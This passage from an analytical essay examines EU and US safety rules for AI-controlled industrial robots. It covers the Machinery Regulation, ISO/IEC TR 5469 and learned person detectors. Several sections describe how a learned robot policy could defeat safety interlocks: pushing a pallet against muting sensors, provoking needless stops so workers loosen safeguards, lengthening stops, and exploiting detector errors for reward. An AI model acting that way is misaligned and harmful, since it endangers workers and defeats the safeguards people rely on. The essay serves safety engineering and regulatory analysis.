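In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of double assessment, which it says will save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected that future delegated acts could undermine existing safeguards, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Ståhl and Romani describe the period until August 2028 as a limbo in which manufacturers can follow AI standards, but these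 cannot replace the missing legal protections.

Machinery would have faced this gap even without the move to Section B, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's own rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028. The move does add a different risk, because the requirements would previously have taken effect automatically, but now the Commission has to write them in time, and either the Parliament or the Council can block them. The change probably makes no difference to the learned policy in the castings cell. The Act's high-risk rules for product safety cover only products that need third-party assessment, and a cell with conventional safeguards does not.

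### The Regulation and the four routes of defeat

| Route of defeat | Closest requirement in the Machinery Regulation | Gap in the castings cell |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the safeguard | No hazardous changes to settings or rules, by machine or operator | A pallet against the muting sensors changes no setting |
| Acting where it does not detect | Stay within the defined movement space | The boundary may be in the wrong place |
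| Leading people to switch it off or loosen it | Safeguards must be hard to bypass and allow essential work | No limit on needless stops |
| Making the stop unsafe or unavailable | Nothing may prevent a stop, and held pieces may not fall | Retraining can lengthen the stop |

A generous reading of the text narrows some of these gaps. Safeguards must "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational", and the text does not limit this to bypassing by people. A market inspector could reasonably apply this requirement to a safeguard whose muting sensors an arm can reach with a pallet.

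Another rule comes close to covering the problem. When somebody has to work with a guard open, the selected operating mode must prevent hazardous movement caused by "voluntary or involuntary action" on the machine's sensors. This addresses accidents like the one at General Motors, where a worker tripped an electric eye while freeing a robot arm. The rule does not apply in normal production, when the castings arm would push its pallet. The Commission could propose extending it to normal production when lawmakers next revise the Regulation.

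### Sorting AI by its role

Engineers need a finer distinction than the one between learned safety functions and everything else. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) classifies each use of AI by its role, called a usage level, and by how well engineers can assure the technique. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but imposes no requirements.

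| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the castings cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety function and able to make its decisions | A learned camera stops the arm when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without making those decisions | A network checks the brakes for signs of wear |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop a safety function | A language model drafts code for the safety controller |
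| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The policy can push a pallet against the muting sensors |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The same policy, once engineers have closed off every such influence |

Level B1 applies if the function that engineers develop with the AI can make decisions automatically, and B2 if it cannot.

The difference between levels C and D matters most for conventional interlocks. To justify placing a learned policy at level D, an integrator would have to check all four routes of defeat, including the arm's stopping time and the number of needless stops. An integrator might assume instead that it is enough for the policy's software to be separate from the safety controller. TR 5469 therefore gives integrators a good reason to examine every route, but it cannot require them to.

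The other half of the scheme has three classes. Engineers can develop and review a Class I technique using existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the necessary assurance. For Class III, they cannot yet identify such methods. A short set of learned rules that an engineer can read in full might be Class I. The learned camera would be Class II at best, and only if its maker could show that the chosen tests and safeguards were sufficient.

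ISO/IEC also warns that continued learning undermines earlier safety tests, because the system's behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested. Repeated training on common cases can make a model worse at rare ones. A camera that keeps learning during ordinary work shifts would see thousands of people walking upright and hardly anyone lying on the floor, so it might become less reliable in an emergency.

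A successor, TS 22440, is planned to have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the project for the first part in May 2024. The scope in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance again includes conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, as in the castings cell. Unlike TR 5469, TS 22440 would give assessors requirements to test against. For the four routes, the most useful requirement would be proof that a controller placed at level D cannot affect the safety function.

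### Robots that balance, and the American rules

Walking robots are hard to reconcile with the Machinery Regulation, which requires a machine to be stable enough not to fall and to create no hazard when it loses power. Power to the moving parts must also be cut after a normal stop. The Regulation allows a stop with the power on for operational reasons, provided that the machine monitors and maintains the stop. This is closer to how the humanoid in the Siemens cell stops, but the robot would still fall if its battery failed.

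Where current technology cannot meet one of the law's objectives, the law requires the maker only to come as close to it as possible. The maker of a humanoid could rely on this provision, though a regulator might ask why a robot with a wheeled base could not do the same work.

In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. The standard would mainly address the fourth route of defeat, an unsafe or unavailable stop. It would be most useful if it included a method for rating the reliability of balancing software, the figure missing from the Siemens study. The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, so makers may sell many humanoids before they have a mature standard to follow. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and likewise found that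 standards lag behind the technology.

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's rules on self-evolving machinery. Its national robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopted the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, so it covers the four routes about as well and has the same gaps. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and relies instead on general rules about machine guarding and lockout, and on employers' general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards.

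The lockout rule can protect a maintenance worker against all four routes, because a robot with its energy isolated cannot move under power whatever it has learned. The rule does not protect someone who walks past during production. OSHA might have to rely on the general duty clause for that person, and it is harder to call a hazard recognised if no public record describes a learned controller defeating a safety-rated interlock. American law also places these duties on the employer, who may know much less about how the policy was trained than the company that sold it.

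### Whether a safety function may learn

Some engineers would keep learning out of safety functions. A light curtain only has to detect a blocked beam, but nobody can write an equally complete specification for recognising a person, who may be crouching, half hidden or carrying a large box. A robot arm that lost reward at every stop might also learn to exploit the person detector's mistakes, as the Road Runner agent did with its blocker.

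The case for allowing learned detectors is that conventional devices have serious weaknesses. A light curtain cannot distinguish a leg from a casting. In the castings cell, castings cause twenty stops in an eight-hour shift. If a worker also enters once an hour, the total is 28. A perfect camera would eliminate the twenty stops caused by castings, and with them much of the motive to defeat the curtain. A camera could also detect someone who is already inside. The 18-year-old killed in December 2024 was inside when a coworker reset the machine.

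EU lawmakers allowed learned safety functions, subject to independent assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation supports this and argues that notified bodies can assess these functions before harmonised standards exist, by reviewing the state of the art, their own staff's competence, tests on models and information from manufacturers. Such a review can show whether a manufacturer worked carefully, but it may not establish how often the detector fails, which a performance level requires.

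The amount of evidence needed is large but not impossible. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. If one person enters the cell each hour, the camera may miss no more than one entry in a million, even before allowing for hardware faults. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a maker would need about

3 / 0.000001 = 3 million entries

without a miss. A thousand cells could collect them in 125 days. But all of them would have to run the same version of the network, and a retrained version would start again from zero. The entries would also have to be varied, because the same worker walking in the same way a thousand times counts for little more than once.

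Most of the disagreement is about whether a camera's learned detector may cancel a stop. If the detector can only add stops, its misses leave people no worse off, as long as they don't start to rely on it, so this use is sensible now. If the detector can make the safety controller ignore an interrupted light beam because it classifies the object as a casting, its mistakes can kill. That use needs the full proof, including tests against a policy trained to exploit the detector's errors.

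A factory can avoid some stops without letting the camera override the light curtain. The camera could signal the motion controller when a casting is about to clip a beam, so that the arm slows down or takes a wider path. Fewer castings would then trip the curtain, and the curtain would still stop the arm whenever something broke a beam.
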